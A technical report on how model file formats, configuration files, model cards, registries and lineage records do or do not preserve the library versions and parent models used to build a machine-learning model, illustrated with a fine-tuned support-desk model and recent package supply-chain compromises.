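Suppose that 80 of the 400 models have no record but are otherwise typical. On average, they include one of the five affected models. The organisation can identify the other four from their records, so it has to check those four and all 80 unknowns, 84 in total. If it knows when the 80 were built, it can rule out all but the 8 built in the bad weeks, which cuts the list to 12. In practice, the 80 are probably at higher risk than typical models, because people who don't record versions are also likely to install whatever is newest.

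A wrong record does more damage than a missing one, because a blank entry at least shows that the model needs checking. Suppose the record for one of the five affected models lists the version the team meant to install, taken from its requirements file, but the machine actually installed the bad release. The organisation would check the other four models and believe it had finished.

Some easy mistakes make entries wrong or useless. In LiteLLM's October attack, the container tags "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to the malicious build for a time, so a record with only a tag would not show which build a team had used. Lists of bad releases can have errors too. The OSV entry for Lightning lists the affected package as *pytorch-lightning*, but Costa found that the attackers published only *lightning* and that *pytorch-lightning* never had a version 2.6.2 or 2.6.3. Anyone who searched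 their records for *pytorch-lightning* would have missed the compromised package.

### What the record costs

Someone training a model can easily record a list of installed packages. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026), a study that ran each experiment on a single GPU, fixed the versions of all 129 installed packages and recorded a hash of its training data. PyPI warns, however, that the list from pip's *freeze* command has only names and versions. To protect against tampering, the list also needs a hash of each package file, because a malicious package can have the same name as the genuine one, as happened in the torchtriton attack.

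Builders have to record the libraries and their versions when they train the model. Since nobody can repeat a training run exactly, Cesarano and Monperrus call the record from the original run the only authoritative account. An organisation that waits for a security alert before asking which versions it used may find that the container no longer exists and the engineer has left.

Ordinary software had a similar problem with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used Java logging library. Writing in SC Media (2026), Dana Simberkoff of AvePoint recalls how hard it was for organisations to find the vulnerable component in their systems, and argues that AI inventories should be kept current instead of being assembled after an incident. Simberkoff is an executive at a software vendor and offers no measurements, but a company with hundreds of models would face much the same search.

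The effort is harder to judge for models an organisation downloads. The organisation can't record library versions that the publisher never supplied, and asking hundreds of publishers would take longer than many of the checks.

### Testing instead, and keeping the list private

A good argument against recording build libraries is that testing a model tells its user more. A test shows whether the model gives bad refund answers, whatever the cause, while a list of libraries shows only that a known problem might be present. Even a complete list of PyTorch and its dependencies would miss many causes. For example, the silent errors that *torchtest2* reviewed included a missing reset step in a user's own training loop, and in another set of bugs, a user had shuffled the questions and the answers separately.

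The cuDNN fault supports this view. The cuDNN version in the TensorFlow image and NVIDIA's notice of the fix were both public, but Coakley and colleagues found the problem only by running the same experiment many times in different environments. After that, anyone who knew the cause and had recorded their cuDNN version could tell whether their own results were suspect, without repeating the 780 runs.

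Tests are better at finding a new fault, while records are better at finding which other models have it. An organisation that can afford only one should probably spend the money on testing the few models it relies on most. The choice is less clear for an organisation with hundreds of models, because testing them all carefully is expensive and records show where to begin.

A published list could also help attackers. Exact versions show which known flaws a company's training machines may still have. A full lockfile can reveal the names of private packages, and the torchtriton attack worked because someone registered a package on the public index under a name that PyTorch used on its own server. But attackers have mostly targeted packages with millions of downloads, which they can find without a company's model card.

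Most of this risk comes from publishing the lockfile, which the company doesn't have to do. It can put the short list on the model card, keep the lockfile in-house, and search it when a customer asks whether the build included a particular release. This works only while the company exists and is willing to answer, and the stranger who uploaded the 4-bit file may never have dealt with the company.

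## What model file formats record

A version number in a model file could belong to the library that trained the weights, the library that last saved them or the tool that converted them to another format. These programs often run months apart and on different machines. Most formats record the library that saved the weights or the tool that converted them, because that program writes the file.

A model file can lack a fact about the build because the format has no field for it or because the saving tool leaves the field empty. The tool can also fill the field with something else, such as its own version number. This causes the most trouble because a reader has no obvious reason to doubt the value.

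The table compares the main formats and the two configuration files that usually come with models made with Hugging Face's libraries. SavedModel is TensorFlow's format, and .keras is the format of Keras, a library for building neural networks. Core ML is Apple's format for running models on its devices.

| File | Where a version or parent could go | What the usual tools write there | What that describes |
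|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch checkpoint | Anywhere, since it can hold any Python object | Nothing about PyTorch's release | – |
| safetensors | An optional set of text labels | The label "format": "pt" | The framework the weights came from |
| GGUF | Fields for author, source, base models and quantisation | The quantisation type, and base models if the model card lists them | The conversion and the parent |
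| ONNX | producer_name, producer_version | The exporting tool and its release | The last export or edit |
| SavedModel | tensorflow_version | The TensorFlow release | The last save |
| .keras | keras_version, date_saved | Both | The last save |
| Core ML | Text labels | The converter's release and the source framework's | The conversion |
| scikit-learn pickle | _sklearn_version | The scikit-learn release | The last save |
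| config.json | transformers_version, _name_or_path | The Transformers release and the model loaded | The last save |
| adapter_config.json | peft_version, base_model_name_or_path, revision | The PEFT release and the base model's name, but usually no revision | The adapter's creation |

### Weights files

PyTorch's standard save function writes a zip archive containing the weights and a pickle file with instructions for reassembling them. The archive also contains a file called *version*, which records the version of the archive layout, not the PyTorch release.

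The pickle can hold almost any Python object, so a training program can add its own data. PyTorch Lightning adds its version number to every checkpoint, a file saved during training so that the run can resume later. An organisation worried about April's compromised releases could look there first. The entry is called "pytorch-lightning_version" even when the installed package was *lightning*, the one the attackers changed. Publishers often release only the weights, in which case the entry remains in the training files and is missing from the download.

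A pickle file can hold a complete build record, but it can also run code when someone loads it. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* cites this risk as the reason to prefer safetensors, which PEFT now uses by default.

A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is plain text in JSON, a common notation for structured data, and lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The weights follow the header. Opening the file can't run code, and a program can find one block by reading the header, without loading the rest of the file. The standard reader rejects headers above 100 MB so that a malicious file can't exhaust the computer's memory.

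The header could hold a build record in its optional entry for text labels of any kind. The list of 129 packages from the single-GPU study would take up about 3 KB there. Transformers and PEFT use the entry only for a single label indicating that the weights came from PyTorch. This is most likely because the function that writes the file receives only the weights, without information about the software that trained them. The training program has that information, but nobody has made it responsible for passing it on.

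GGUF files start with a long list of named entries, including the configuration and the tokeniser's vocabulary. The format also defines optional entries for the author, licence, source repository and base models. llama.cpp's converter fills in the base models if the model card's header names them. If the card doesn't name the model itself, the converter can fall back on the _name_or_path entry in config.json. For a merged model, that entry often contains the base model's name, so the merged model's file could end up labelled as the base model.

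The quantisation tool records the quantisation type, such as Q4_K_M. If the user supplied an importance matrix, the tool also records the matrix's file name and usually the name of the dataset used to compute it. The "general.quantization_version" entry changes only when the layout of the quantised numbers changes. None of the format's standard entries records the llama.cpp release, so two files made with different versions of the code can have identical metadata.

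### Formats with a field for the producer

Of the model formats, ONNX has the closest equivalent to the label that the GCC compiler leaves in a program. It has fields for the name and version of the tool that produced the file, and PyTorch's exporter fills in both. PyTorch is also used to train models, so a reader could easily think that "pytorch" and a release number refer to the training rather than the export. If someone then quantises the file with ONNX Runtime, a program for running ONNX models, its quantiser replaces the producer name with its own, and the PyTorch version is lost.

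TensorFlow automatically writes its version into every SavedModel and overwrites any value the user has put there. Keras stores its version and the date of the save. The date can help narrow a search, but a model trained in March and saved again in June will have the June date.

Apple's conversion tool, coremltools, records more than the other converters here. It writes its own version and the source framework's version into the file, for example "torch==2.1.0". But the framework version is the one installed on the machine that converted the model, which may differ from the one used to train it.

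A saved scikit-learn model contains the version number of the library that saved it. If a user loads the file under a different release, scikit-learn shows a warning with both version numbers. If the user ignores the warning and saves the model again, the new release's number replaces the original in the new file.

### The version in config.json

Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) reports that more than 750,000 models on the company's hub were compatible with Transformers in December 2025. Their config.json files, which Transformers writes whenever someone saves a model, are therefore the most common place to find a library version.

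In the 4.x code reproduced in Hugging Face's *configuration utils*, the Transformers library saves a model's configuration by copying its settings and setting transformers_version to the release that is running. An earlier copy of the same code on Hugging Face shows that loading a model reads the old version number into memory, but the next save replaces it. So transformers_version identifies the release that last saved the configuration. It matches the release that trained the model only if nobody has since saved the model under another one.

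Suppose the support-desk company trained its adapter in September 2024 with Transformers 4.45, shortly before the gradient accumulation error became widely known. The following spring it merged the adapter into the base model using 4.50, so the merged model's config.json contains "4.50.0". Someone checking a collection of models for the error would see a version released after the fix and rule this model out, although the error may well have affected its training.

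Development versions cause a smaller problem. The development code that Hugging Face offered as an early fix was labeled 4.46.0.dev0 both before and after the change, and Transformers adds nothing to distinguish the two.

Models made of several networks lose a little more version information. CLIP, for example, connects images with text and has separate configurations for its image and text networks. The code deletes the version from each configuration and keeps one version number for the whole model, even if different releases produced the two networks.

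People also read the entry as a minimum requirement. Lightrun's *"transformers_version" is not enforced* reposts a 2022 complaint from a user who had loaded PolyCoder, a model for writing code. The model's configuration listed version 4.23.1, and the user had 4.21.1. The model loaded without an error but, according to the user, made incorrect predictions. The user asked why the field existed if the library didn't enforce it. Transformers can match configurations to releases by file name. A repository can contain several configuration files with version numbers in their names, and the library picks the one with the highest version number that isn't above its own.

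Enforcing the entry might have helped that user, but it wouldn't make the number a better guide to how the model was trained. Documenting the entry might prevent some misreadings. The official reference for Transformers 5, Hugging Face's *Configuration*, doesn't mention transformers_version, although files saved with version 5 still contain it.

### What config.json keeps about the parent

When someone loads a model, Transformers stores the name or folder path they entered and can save it as _name_or_path. In the rockchatbot configuration that Ajibode and colleagues reproduce, this entry is "microsoft/DialoGPT-small", which identifies the parent. If the company had loaded its base model from a folder on its own server, the entry would contain the folder's path, which means nothing to outsiders. The entry also records only one step of a model's history, so if someone downloads the merged model,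 loads it by its hub name and saves it again, the merged model's name replaces the base model's.

When Transformers downloads a model from the hub, it keeps the commit hash, which identifies the exact state of the repository, in memory. It deletes this hash before writing config.json, possibly because readers of a new repository might mistake it for the new model's own version. Recording the hash in a field clearly named as the base model's version would take one line.

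A publisher can add that line by hand. The 4.x code keeps entries it doesn't recognise, so an invented entry such as "base_model_commit" or "trl_version" would survive if someone loaded the model and saved it again. But without an agreed name for the entry, no one else's software would look for it.

### The adapter's configuration file

Fine-tuning with an adapter doesn't produce a config.json. The forum thread *Config.json is not saving after finetuning Llama 2* explains that saving a LoRA model produces only the adapter's weights and an adapter_config.json. According to the PEFT documentation, saving also produces a model card with a few entries already filled in.

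PEFT adapter files did not record the library version until release 0.18.0 in November 2025, according to release notes mirrored by SourceForge (2025). Unlike Transformers, PEFT fills in peft_version only if the entry is empty, as its configuration code shows (copied in Hugging Face's *Ramzes / src /peft /config.py*). A test in Hugging Face's *Ramzes / peft /tests /test_config.py*, a copy of the library's own tests, confirms this. It saves an adapter under one version, simulates installing another, loads the adapter and checks that the original version is still there.

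This makes peft_version a better record of the build than transformers_version, but the code has some odd consequences:

- An adapter made before 0.18 has no version, so a newer PEFT treats the entry as empty and fills in its own number on loading. If the user then saves the adapter, a file trained with 0.13 can contain "0.18.0".
- If someone creates an adapter with 0.18 and later trains it further with 0.20, the file still contains 0.18, because PEFT keeps the stored number.
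- PEFT drops entries it doesn't recognise, with a warning, so that older releases can load newer files. A release that has this behaviour but predates peft_version would therefore remove the version if it loaded and saved the adapter. An entry such as "trl_version" that the company added itself would disappear in the same way.

PEFT records development versions more carefully than Transformers does. It tries to add the commit hash of its own code to the version, and writes "UNKNOWN" if it can't find one. This is more useful than a blank because it shows that PEFT searched for the hash.

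The adapter file also has two fields for the parent. The first, base_model_name_or_path, is usually correct because software relies on it. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the loading function reads this field to find the base model, then applies the adapter to it. A wrong name therefore causes an error. A local folder path works for the company but fails for everyone else, which at least makes the mistake visible.

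The second field, revision, is for the exact version of the base model. Both full examples in the PEFT documentation have "revision": null. Without a revision, PEFT later loads whatever version of the base model is current. This makes no difference while the base model stays the same, but if its developer uploads corrected weights, the adapter will load without an error onto a model it was never trained on. The Transformers library, running in the same program, often has the commit hash that could fill this field, but PEFT doesn't receive it.

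According to its documentation, PEFT requires only two entries in this file for a LoRA adapter, the adapter's type and the layers it applies to. The documentation recommends including others, such as the base model's name, to help people understand and share the model. Hugging Face's current *Configuration* reference page, for PEFT 0.20, doesn't explain peft_version.

### The support-desk model in four steps

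When the company finishes training, its output folder contains adapter_config.json and the adapter's weights. Hugging Face's standard training program, on which TRL builds, also saves its settings in training_args.bin. This file includes the gradient accumulation setting, which config.json lacks, but no library versions. It is a pickle file, which can run code when loaded, so a cautious outsider might not want to open it.

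Merging an adapter into its base model removes most of the adapter's metadata. Saving the merged model writes the full weights and a config.json, but no adapter_config.json. The PEFT documentation warns that users can't undo the merge or switch the adapter off afterwards. It also describes a "hacky" alternative for LoRA, which loads the adapter directly into a Transformers model and changes an internal setting so the library saves everything together. This method doesn't save an adapter file either.

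The stranger's converter then copies only the settings that llama.cpp needs from config.json, such as the number of layers and attention heads. It leaves out transformers_version and any lines the company added by hand, though another save in Transformers would have kept the hand-added lines. The table shows what happens to each fact through the four steps. It leaves out the model card, which people and tools can fill in at any point.

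| Fact | Adapter saved | Merged | Converted and quantised | Uploaded by the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the base model | Yes | Often, as the name or path the company loaded | Only if the company's model card listed it | No change |
| Exact version of the base model | Only if the company entered it | No | No | No |
| LoRA settings, such as the adapter's size | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gradient accumulation setting | Yes, in training_args.bin | No | No | No |
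| PEFT release | From 0.18 onwards | No | No | No |
| Transformers release used in training | No | Only if the company merged with the same release | No | No |
| PyTorch and TRL releases | No | No | No | No |
| Date of training | On the company's disk | No, only the date of the merge | No | No, only the date of the upload |
| Quantisation type | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| llama.cpp release | – | – | No | No |

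Most of this information is lost when the company merges the adapter into the base model on its own machine, which is also where the loss is easiest to prevent. The company could upload a copy of adapter_config.json with the merged weights, along with a text file listing the training settings and library versions. Transformers wouldn't need either file to load the merged model. It would be better to give the copy another name, because software that detects adapters automatically might otherwise mistake the merged model for an adapter.

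The converter wouldn't read the renamed file either. But GGUF accepts extra entries, so the stranger could add the company's library versions and the llama.cpp release to the 4-bit file, where they would stay with the weights whenever someone copied it.

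## What model hubs and registries record

The model card could record most of the information that the file formats lose, because its owner can add any text to it at any time. But Hugging Face's site mostly just displays the card's free text. The site reads the YAML header above that text to run its search filters and to show licences and loading instructions.

### What the header is for

Hugging Face requires little of the information it asks uploaders to provide. Its release checklist asks for the model's task, language, hardware needs, test results and limitations, among other things, but the model card itself is optional. When someone uploads a card with Hugging Face's Python library, the library checks it against the site's rules and stops with an error if it fails, according to Hugging Face's *Repository Cards*. A card that names no library still passes, because the library_name field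 is optional.

The library_name field determines which loading code the site shows, though readers can easily mistake it for a record of the training library. The checklist's example sets it to "transformers" to show that a model works with Transformers. According to Hugging Face's *Integrate your library with the Hub*, developers who register their library's name get a label and a link on model pages, code snippets for loading the model, and a rule for counting downloads, none of which depends on how the model was trained.

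Hugging Face staff sometimes propose a `library_name` value for other people's models. In *Add pipeline_tag and library_name to metadata*, staff member nielsr suggested adding "transformers" to a model's header so that the site would show loading code and a "Use in Transformers" button. People who did not train the model can fill in the field correctly because they only need to know which library loads the files.

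If the field is blank, the site looks for a library's name among the tags and then guesses from the files. For example, a file ending in .nemo suggests NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit. According to Hugging Face's guide to model cards, the site used to treat any repository with a config.json as a Transformers model if nothing else identified its library, but stopped doing so for repositories created after August 2024. On an older model's page, "Transformers" may therefore be a guess.

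The site's supported libraries include tools for training models and tools for running them. In the table in Hugging Face's *Libraries*, RL-Baselines3-Zoo is a training framework, Unity Sentis runs models inside a game engine, and Transformers both trains and runs models. For the support-desk model, the right value is "transformers", although TRL ran the fine-tuning. The stranger's 4-bit copy could easily inherit that value, even though the laptop runs it with llama.cpp.

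The header has no field for the library's version, but it does have one for training hardware, in an optional block about carbon emissions. The checklist's example is "8xA100 GPUs". Few people seem to fill it in. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, by Hugging Face's policy staff, examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models. People would probably leave a field for library versions blank just as often if they had to fill it in themselves.

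### Cards that training tools write

Hugging Face advises developers of training libraries to generate a short card with some information on how the user trained the model. Its own libraries record more. When someone uploads a model from Transformers' standard training program, the program writes a card that lists the main settings, such as the learning rate, the random seed and any gradient accumulation. The card ends with a "Framework versions" list, which gives the versions of Transformers, PyTorch, Datasets (a data-loading library) and Tokenizers.

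Recent releases of TRL generate their own model card, which adds TRL's version but leaves out the training settings. PEFT adds a line for itself when it saves an adapter. The PyTorch entry often ends in a code such as "+cu121", which identifies the CUDA version that PyTorch's developers compiled it for. Together, these entries would cover six of the nine items on the short list that the support-desk company ought to publish, leaving out the exact version of the base model, the GPU driver and the filtering script.

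Many public models could include a record of library versions with no extra work by the uploader. The program that writes the model card takes the version numbers from the software running at the time, normally just after training, so they are a better guide than the version number in config.json, which changes with every save. But if a team upgrades its libraries halfway through a long run, the card lists only the later versions. If someone saves an adapter again with a newer version of PEFT, PEFT can add a second version line without showing which release was used for training.

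Anyone with write access to the repository can change or delete the list, and Hugging Face doesn't compare it with the weights. The repository's version history usually shows such edits, though an owner can collapse the history into a single version.

These lists are difficult to search because the site's model filters use the header and the tags, not the free text. Users cannot, for example, filter for every model trained with a Transformers release before 4.46. They could download the cards and search the text, but the wording varies: Transformers writes "Transformers 4.45.0", TRL writes "Transformers: 4.45.0", and uploaders rewrite or translate what the tools produce. The site already scans the free text for links to research papers, extracts each paper's identifier and turns it into a tag that users can filter by. It could do the same for version lists, which its own libraries write in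 a nearly fixed form.

The list, like adapter_config.json, tends to disappear when someone merges an adapter. Suppose the company uses Transformers' upload function to put the merged model in a new repository. The repository has no card, so the function writes a blank one. One such card on Hugging Face has "library_name: transformers" at the top and "[More Information Needed]" where the developer's name should be. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* leaves the sections on training procedure and technical specifications to the developer who ran the training, so a colleague who only did the merge may not be able to complete them. The original version list stays with the adapter, which the company may never have published.

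Even if the company pastes the list of library versions into the new card, the stranger's conversion can remove it. GGUF-my-repo copies the original card's header, which has no field for those versions, and replaces the text with instructions for running the new file.

Uploaders could work around this by putting the versions in tags. They can invent any tag, users can filter by it, and the conversion service copies tags along with the rest of the header. A tag such as "trained-with-trl-0.12.0" would be clumsy but searchable if enough uploaders agreed on the form.

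Other card formats do include an entry for training software. Google's *Explore a model card* describes an entry that names the software used to train the model and may also explain the benefits of using it. In Google's cards for its open-weight Gemma models, that entry lists JAX and ML Pathways without versions. This description helps readers understand how Google works, but it wouldn't help them check whether a model was built with a faulty release.

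### Registries that record the environment

Many companies also keep their models in a private registry, and some registries record software automatically. One widely used registry is part of MLflow, an open-source system for tracking experiments.

When a training script saves a model to MLflow, the system creates a folder containing the weights, a description file called MLmodel and a requirements.txt file that lists Python packages with exact versions. MLflow builds this list automatically, usually by loading the saved model in a separate process, recording which packages Python imports, and looking up the installed version of each.

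This method finds run dependencies. For the support-desk model, the list would include PyTorch and Transformers, which are needed to load it. If the script saved the model as soon as training finished, the listed versions would be the ones used in training. TRL would be missing unless an engineer added it by hand. The rest of the build information is in MLflow's record of the training run, which can hold the settings, the test scores and the exact version of the training code. The saved model contains that record's identifier.

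Other systems package the model in a container. Cog, an open-source tool from the hosting company Replicate, builds an image from a short file that specifies the Python version and packages. The image is mainly for running the model, so it has the same limitation as MLflow's list. Amazon's SageMaker comes closer to a build record because it keeps the address of the container image used for each training job. That image contains TRL and everything else in the container. But if the address ends in a tag such as "latest", it may later point to a different image, as the LiteLLM tags did in October.

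According to JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog*, the company's commercial registry automatically fills in a bill of materials for each model. For models that customers train themselves, it draws on the training job logs. Staff can edit some of the fields and export the result in a standard format for auditors. This is the vendor's own description, and how much the product records about libraries will depend on what the logs contain.

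Most of this information isn't included when a company publishes a model. Transformers' upload function sends the weights, the configuration and a card, but doesn't retrieve anything from MLflow. An engineer could upload the whole MLflow folder, but the training run's identifier would point to a private server that outsiders can't reach, and Transformers would ignore the folder's requirements file when loading the model. The container image normally stays on the company's systems.

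Hugging Face has used exact package versions for at least one purpose, running scikit-learn models on its site. skops, a helper library for scikit-learn, could prepare a model for upload, and skops' *Model Cards for scikit-learn* explains that the card's header helps make the site's test widgets work. The upload helper also wrote the versions of the required packages into a configuration file for software to use, as with package.json, because running the model on the site depended on having suitable packages installed.

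### A score for 97,940 models

Erfan and colleagues collected 2,942,466 public model records from Hugging Face in 2026 to measure how much information the repositories contain. The most common library labels were transformers, safetensors, peft and diffusers. Safetensors is a file format, so the labels are a poor guide to training software. They then kept only the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the total. This probably makes documentation look more complete than it is across all the models, because people seem less likely to document models that few others use.

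Erfan and colleagues generated an AI bill of materials for each model with a tool from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance. The tool reads the model's card, its configuration files and the site's information about the repository. It records the results in CycloneDX, a standard format for bills of materials, and scores the bill out of 100. The researchers checked 100 of the bills by hand to confirm that their scores matched the tool's reports.

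The score has five categories, each with a fixed number of points. In each category, the tool multiplies the points available by the fraction of fields present. It adds the five results and then applies penalties. Two or three missing "critical" fields reduce the total by 10%, four or more reduce it by 20%, and five or more missing "important" fields reduce it by another 5%.

| Category | Points available | Average share of fields present | Average points |
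|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100.00% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External links | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

The points add up to 57.0, and the average final score was 54.31, close to 5% lower, so nearly every model seems to have taken the smallest penalty. Scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7, and half of them fell between 50.9 and 58.1.

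Licences appeared in 73.14% of the bills, training datasets in 39.35%, hyperparameters (the settings of a model or its training) in 25.40%, technical limitations in 16.74% and links to papers in 13.50%. Almost every bill had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text. The field for training information was empty in all 97,940 bills.

Models documented in one respect tend to be documented in others. Of the models that linked to a paper and named a dataset, 49.04% also described technical limitations, compared with 7.16% of those that did neither. This may only be because research groups write longer model cards.

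### Testing the score

The published field list has no entry for training libraries or their versions, so a model could score 100 without any record of PyTorch or TRL, even though OWASP's page for the tool defines an AI bill of materials as an inventory that includes libraries. The published list may be missing one field, because the percentages for basic facts fit a category of seven fields, while the study's table lists six. If there is a seventh field, no model in the sample had it.

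A nearly empty repository still scores about 47. The required fields identify the bill's own format, version and serial number, and the tool fills these in itself, so every model gets 20 points regardless of its documentation. The lowest percentages in the five categories (100%, 40%, 71.5%, 6% and 50%) give 49.1 points. A 5% penalty reduces this to 46.6, which matches the lowest score in the sample. The average model scored fewer than 8 points above this minimum.

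The least believable results are the seven model-card fields that were empty in every bill, including intended use, ethical considerations and evaluation metrics. If one publisher in a thousand had filled in a given field, about 98 bills would have contained it. The model cards that Transformers generates list the training settings under a "training procedure" heading, so many of these models almost certainly had some information about training.

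An independent study, *Responsible AI in the OSS* by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, examined 456,545 Hugging Face models that were ready for use in June 2024 and found that about 15.9% had documentation of how the developer had evaluated them. At that rate, roughly 15,600 of the 97,940 models would have such documentation. The two counts cover different groups of models and use different definitions, but neither difference could plausibly reduce 15,600 to zero.

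The tool's method may explain the gap. *Introduction to SBOM, AIBOM and Their Tools*, a personal blog post by hsiangjenli, describes how an earlier version worked in November 2025. It took some facts from structured data and searched the card's text for others, including information about training, using fixed patterns. Where it found nothing, it could insert a fallback value. Patterns that don't match how people write would produce zeros, and fallback values would produce descriptions that are nearly always present but rarely meaningful. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction may have affected which fields appear. OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) lists field checks, scoring and extraction among the things the project was still improving.

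According to the same blog post, the tool took hyperparameters from configuration files. If it still does, the 25.40% figure probably counts settings like the number of layers and reveals little about learning rates or gradient accumulation.

Links to source code could be more useful to a downloader, because a code repository may contain the training script and a dependency file. The bills included such links for 58.70% of models, but the pattern across tasks looks suspicious. For image classification, text classification and two other kinds of task, all sixteen groups in the published breakdown had links in 100.00% of cases. For text generation, the figure was as low as 40.14%. Publishers are unlikely to have linked code for every image model, so the tool may have treated the tasks differently, or some of the links may lead back to Hugging Face.

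The licence and dataset figures are easier to believe because both have their own fields in the card's header. The dataset figure shows that most publishers of fairly popular models don't fill in that field, or at least not in a way the tool can read, even though Hugging Face labels it clearly.

A high score isn't evidence that a model's build was recorded either. The 269 models with the top score of 68.7 were mostly well-known language models and redistributed copies of them, and many were GGUF files. The stranger's 4-bit model could get the top score without any record of the llama.cpp release used to make it. Erfan and colleagues warn developers not to assume that a bill of materials is complete just because it exists.

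### Other counts, and asking the publisher

Earlier surveys reached similar conclusions on smaller or older samples. D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025), in *ALOHA*, built a different generator and tested it on 312 Hugging Face models. It retrieved the essential fields, but incomplete metadata and the lack of a standard model card remained problems. Chakraborti and colleagues found that only 2.2% of their 456,545 models documented risks. Among 789 models on a public leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to do so.

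*Model Card Metadata Collection from Hugging Face* reports that the hub grew from about 0.5 million models in February 2024 to more than 1.4 million in March 2025. The 2026 snapshot has more than twice the March 2025 number. It includes 1,145,805 repositories created in 2025, or about 3,100 a day, which is too many for anyone to check their cards by hand.

These surveys count licences, datasets, evaluations and risks, but library versions are harder to find in their figures. Securin's *Bringing in the BoM Squad* identified more than 3,000 libraries across Hugging Face, but it counted library names rather than versions. Liu and colleagues' count of dependency files is closer, though it covers code on GitHub. A direct estimate would be fairly easy to make by drawing a random sample of a few thousand model cards, counting how many contain a "Framework versions" list, and comparing adapters with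 merged and quantised models. If the list does disappear in merging and conversion, the difference should be large.

A downloader who can't find a version can ask for it on the model's community tab. In *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer studied 11,278 discussions from these tabs that contained questions, up to January 2024. They judged that a properly completed standard card would have answered 42.5% of the questions they analysed, and recommended that publishers add more about development, including data preprocessing and training code.

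About 31% of the questions had received no reply, and one that went unanswered for a day was unlikely to get an answer. Discussions typically had two replies when the publisher took part and none otherwise. For the support-desk model, a question about TRL therefore has to go to the company's page. The stranger whose page the laptop's owner downloaded from could answer only questions about llama.cpp.

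## Which models a model was made from

The stranger doesn't know which TRL release was used to train the support-desk model, but does know which repository the 4-bit file came from. That link is part of the file's lineage, the record of which earlier models it was made from and by what steps.

Lineage is easiest to describe as a graph in which each node is an artefact, such as a base model or an adapter, and each edge is a transformation that turned one artefact into another. *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an edge by the base model, the derived model and the operation between them. The support-desk model's graph has five edges.

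| Parent | Step | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Fine-tuning | Adapter |
| Base model | Merging | Merged model |
| Adapter | Merging | Merged model |
| Merged model | Conversion | 16-bit GGUF file |
| 16-bit GGUF file | Quantisation | 4-bit GGUF file |

The company kept its adapter private and the stranger uploaded only the final 4-bit file, so a downloader can at best trace that file to the merged model and from there to the base model.

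Lineage is the record of which parent models a model was made from. A complete build record would list those parents as well as the tools, but people often have one record without the other. The stranger's page can list the company's model and omit the llama.cpp release. The company could have the opposite problem if it kept a full lockfile but loaded the base model from a folder called "base". A year later it would know every library version but might not know which model had been in the folder.

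A lineage record should name the step that produced a model as well as its parent, because some steps change a model's behaviour much more than others. Chen and colleagues compared popular models with their parents on several risks, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The median success rate of these attacks rose by 22 percentage points in 19 cases of ordinary fine-tuning, while the median change was zero in 16 cases of adapter training. Merged models tended to match either their safest or their riskiest parent and were rarely near the parents' average. These samples are small, but they suggest that "derived from" is too vague to show what a model inherited.

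### Where a simple family tree fails

A merged model has several parents. The most that Chen and colleagues found was 65, for a small language model called BAHAMUTH-PURGED-3.2-1B. A quantised copy of it also lists 65 parents, probably because a person or tool copied the list from the original's card. Quantisation starts from one model, so the copy has one parent and 65 grandparents, and someone who trusted its card would miss the merge in between. A list of parents also omits the proportions in which they were mixed, and the same parents in different proportions make a different model.

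Two models can be mistaken for one when they share a name. The names Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B and mlx-community/Qwen3-0.6B differ only in the publisher's account. The second model is a conversion of the first to another format, though its card wrongly calls it a fine-tune. A hash of the weights file would distinguish them.

A base model's developer may upload new weights under the same name after an adapter has been trained on the old ones. An accurate graph therefore needs a separate node for each version of the base model.

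Chen and colleagues found that 13,666 base models, roughly 28% of the total, had changes over 17 weeks in 2025 that looked like more than edits to documentation. They judged this partly from words such as "update" and "fix" in the titles of the changes, so some of the updates may not have touched the weights. Only 1,899 repositories on the site used the model card's field for pointing to a newer version. In an average week, publishers also delete about 127 base models, which leaves 528 models built from them untraceable. An adapter whose base has been deleted can't be used unless somebody kept a copy of the base.

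People disagree about whether a model trained on another model's outputs is its child. The annotation instructions for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) count a model as derived only if it uses another model's weights, which excludes most distilled models. Ajibode and colleagues count distillation as a way of reusing a parent. The narrower rule is enough for checking which base an adapter fits, but someone tracing a recurring fault in the support model's answers would also want to know about the teacher. A link labelled "distillation" would suit both uses, though if the teacher was available only through a company's API, there is no file for the link to point to.

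### How uploaders declare a parent

On Hugging Face, the uploader names the parent model in the base_model field of the model card's header. According to Hugging Face, the field takes the hub name of one model or a list of several. The site infers whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised version, and the uploader can correct this in a second field, base_model_relation. The model's page then shows its parent, and users can search for all models derived from a particular base.

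The guide describes no way to add a commit hash, so the header can name the base model without fixing its version.

The four types of relationship don't include conversion, distillation or pruning (removing parts of a network to make it smaller). The longest chain Chen and colleagues found has 40 steps, from Cohere's Command R to a model called command-r-1-layer. Every step counts as fine-tuning, although the final model's name suggests its maker was removing layers.

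Uploaders sometimes leave the field blank because they don't know about it. In *Add base_model metadata*, staff member davanstrien proposed adding the parent's name to someone else's quantised model so that it would appear in the site's model tree. The reply was "Oh ok thank you!", and the publisher accepted the change.

### How many models have a declared link

Chen and colleagues collected the cards of all 1,817,398 public models on Hugging Face on 25 June 2025. They report 540,838 dependency relations, of which 79% are fine-tuning (including adapters), 19% quantisation and 2% merging. They also give 540,838 as the number of derived models, which fits better because each of the 12,799 merged models should have at least two parents, so there must be more relations than derived models.

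In all, 566,022 models (31%) had a declared link, either to a parent or from a child, and they received 88% of all downloads. The other 69% had no declared link, but some of them will have been trained from scratch and so have no parent to declare.

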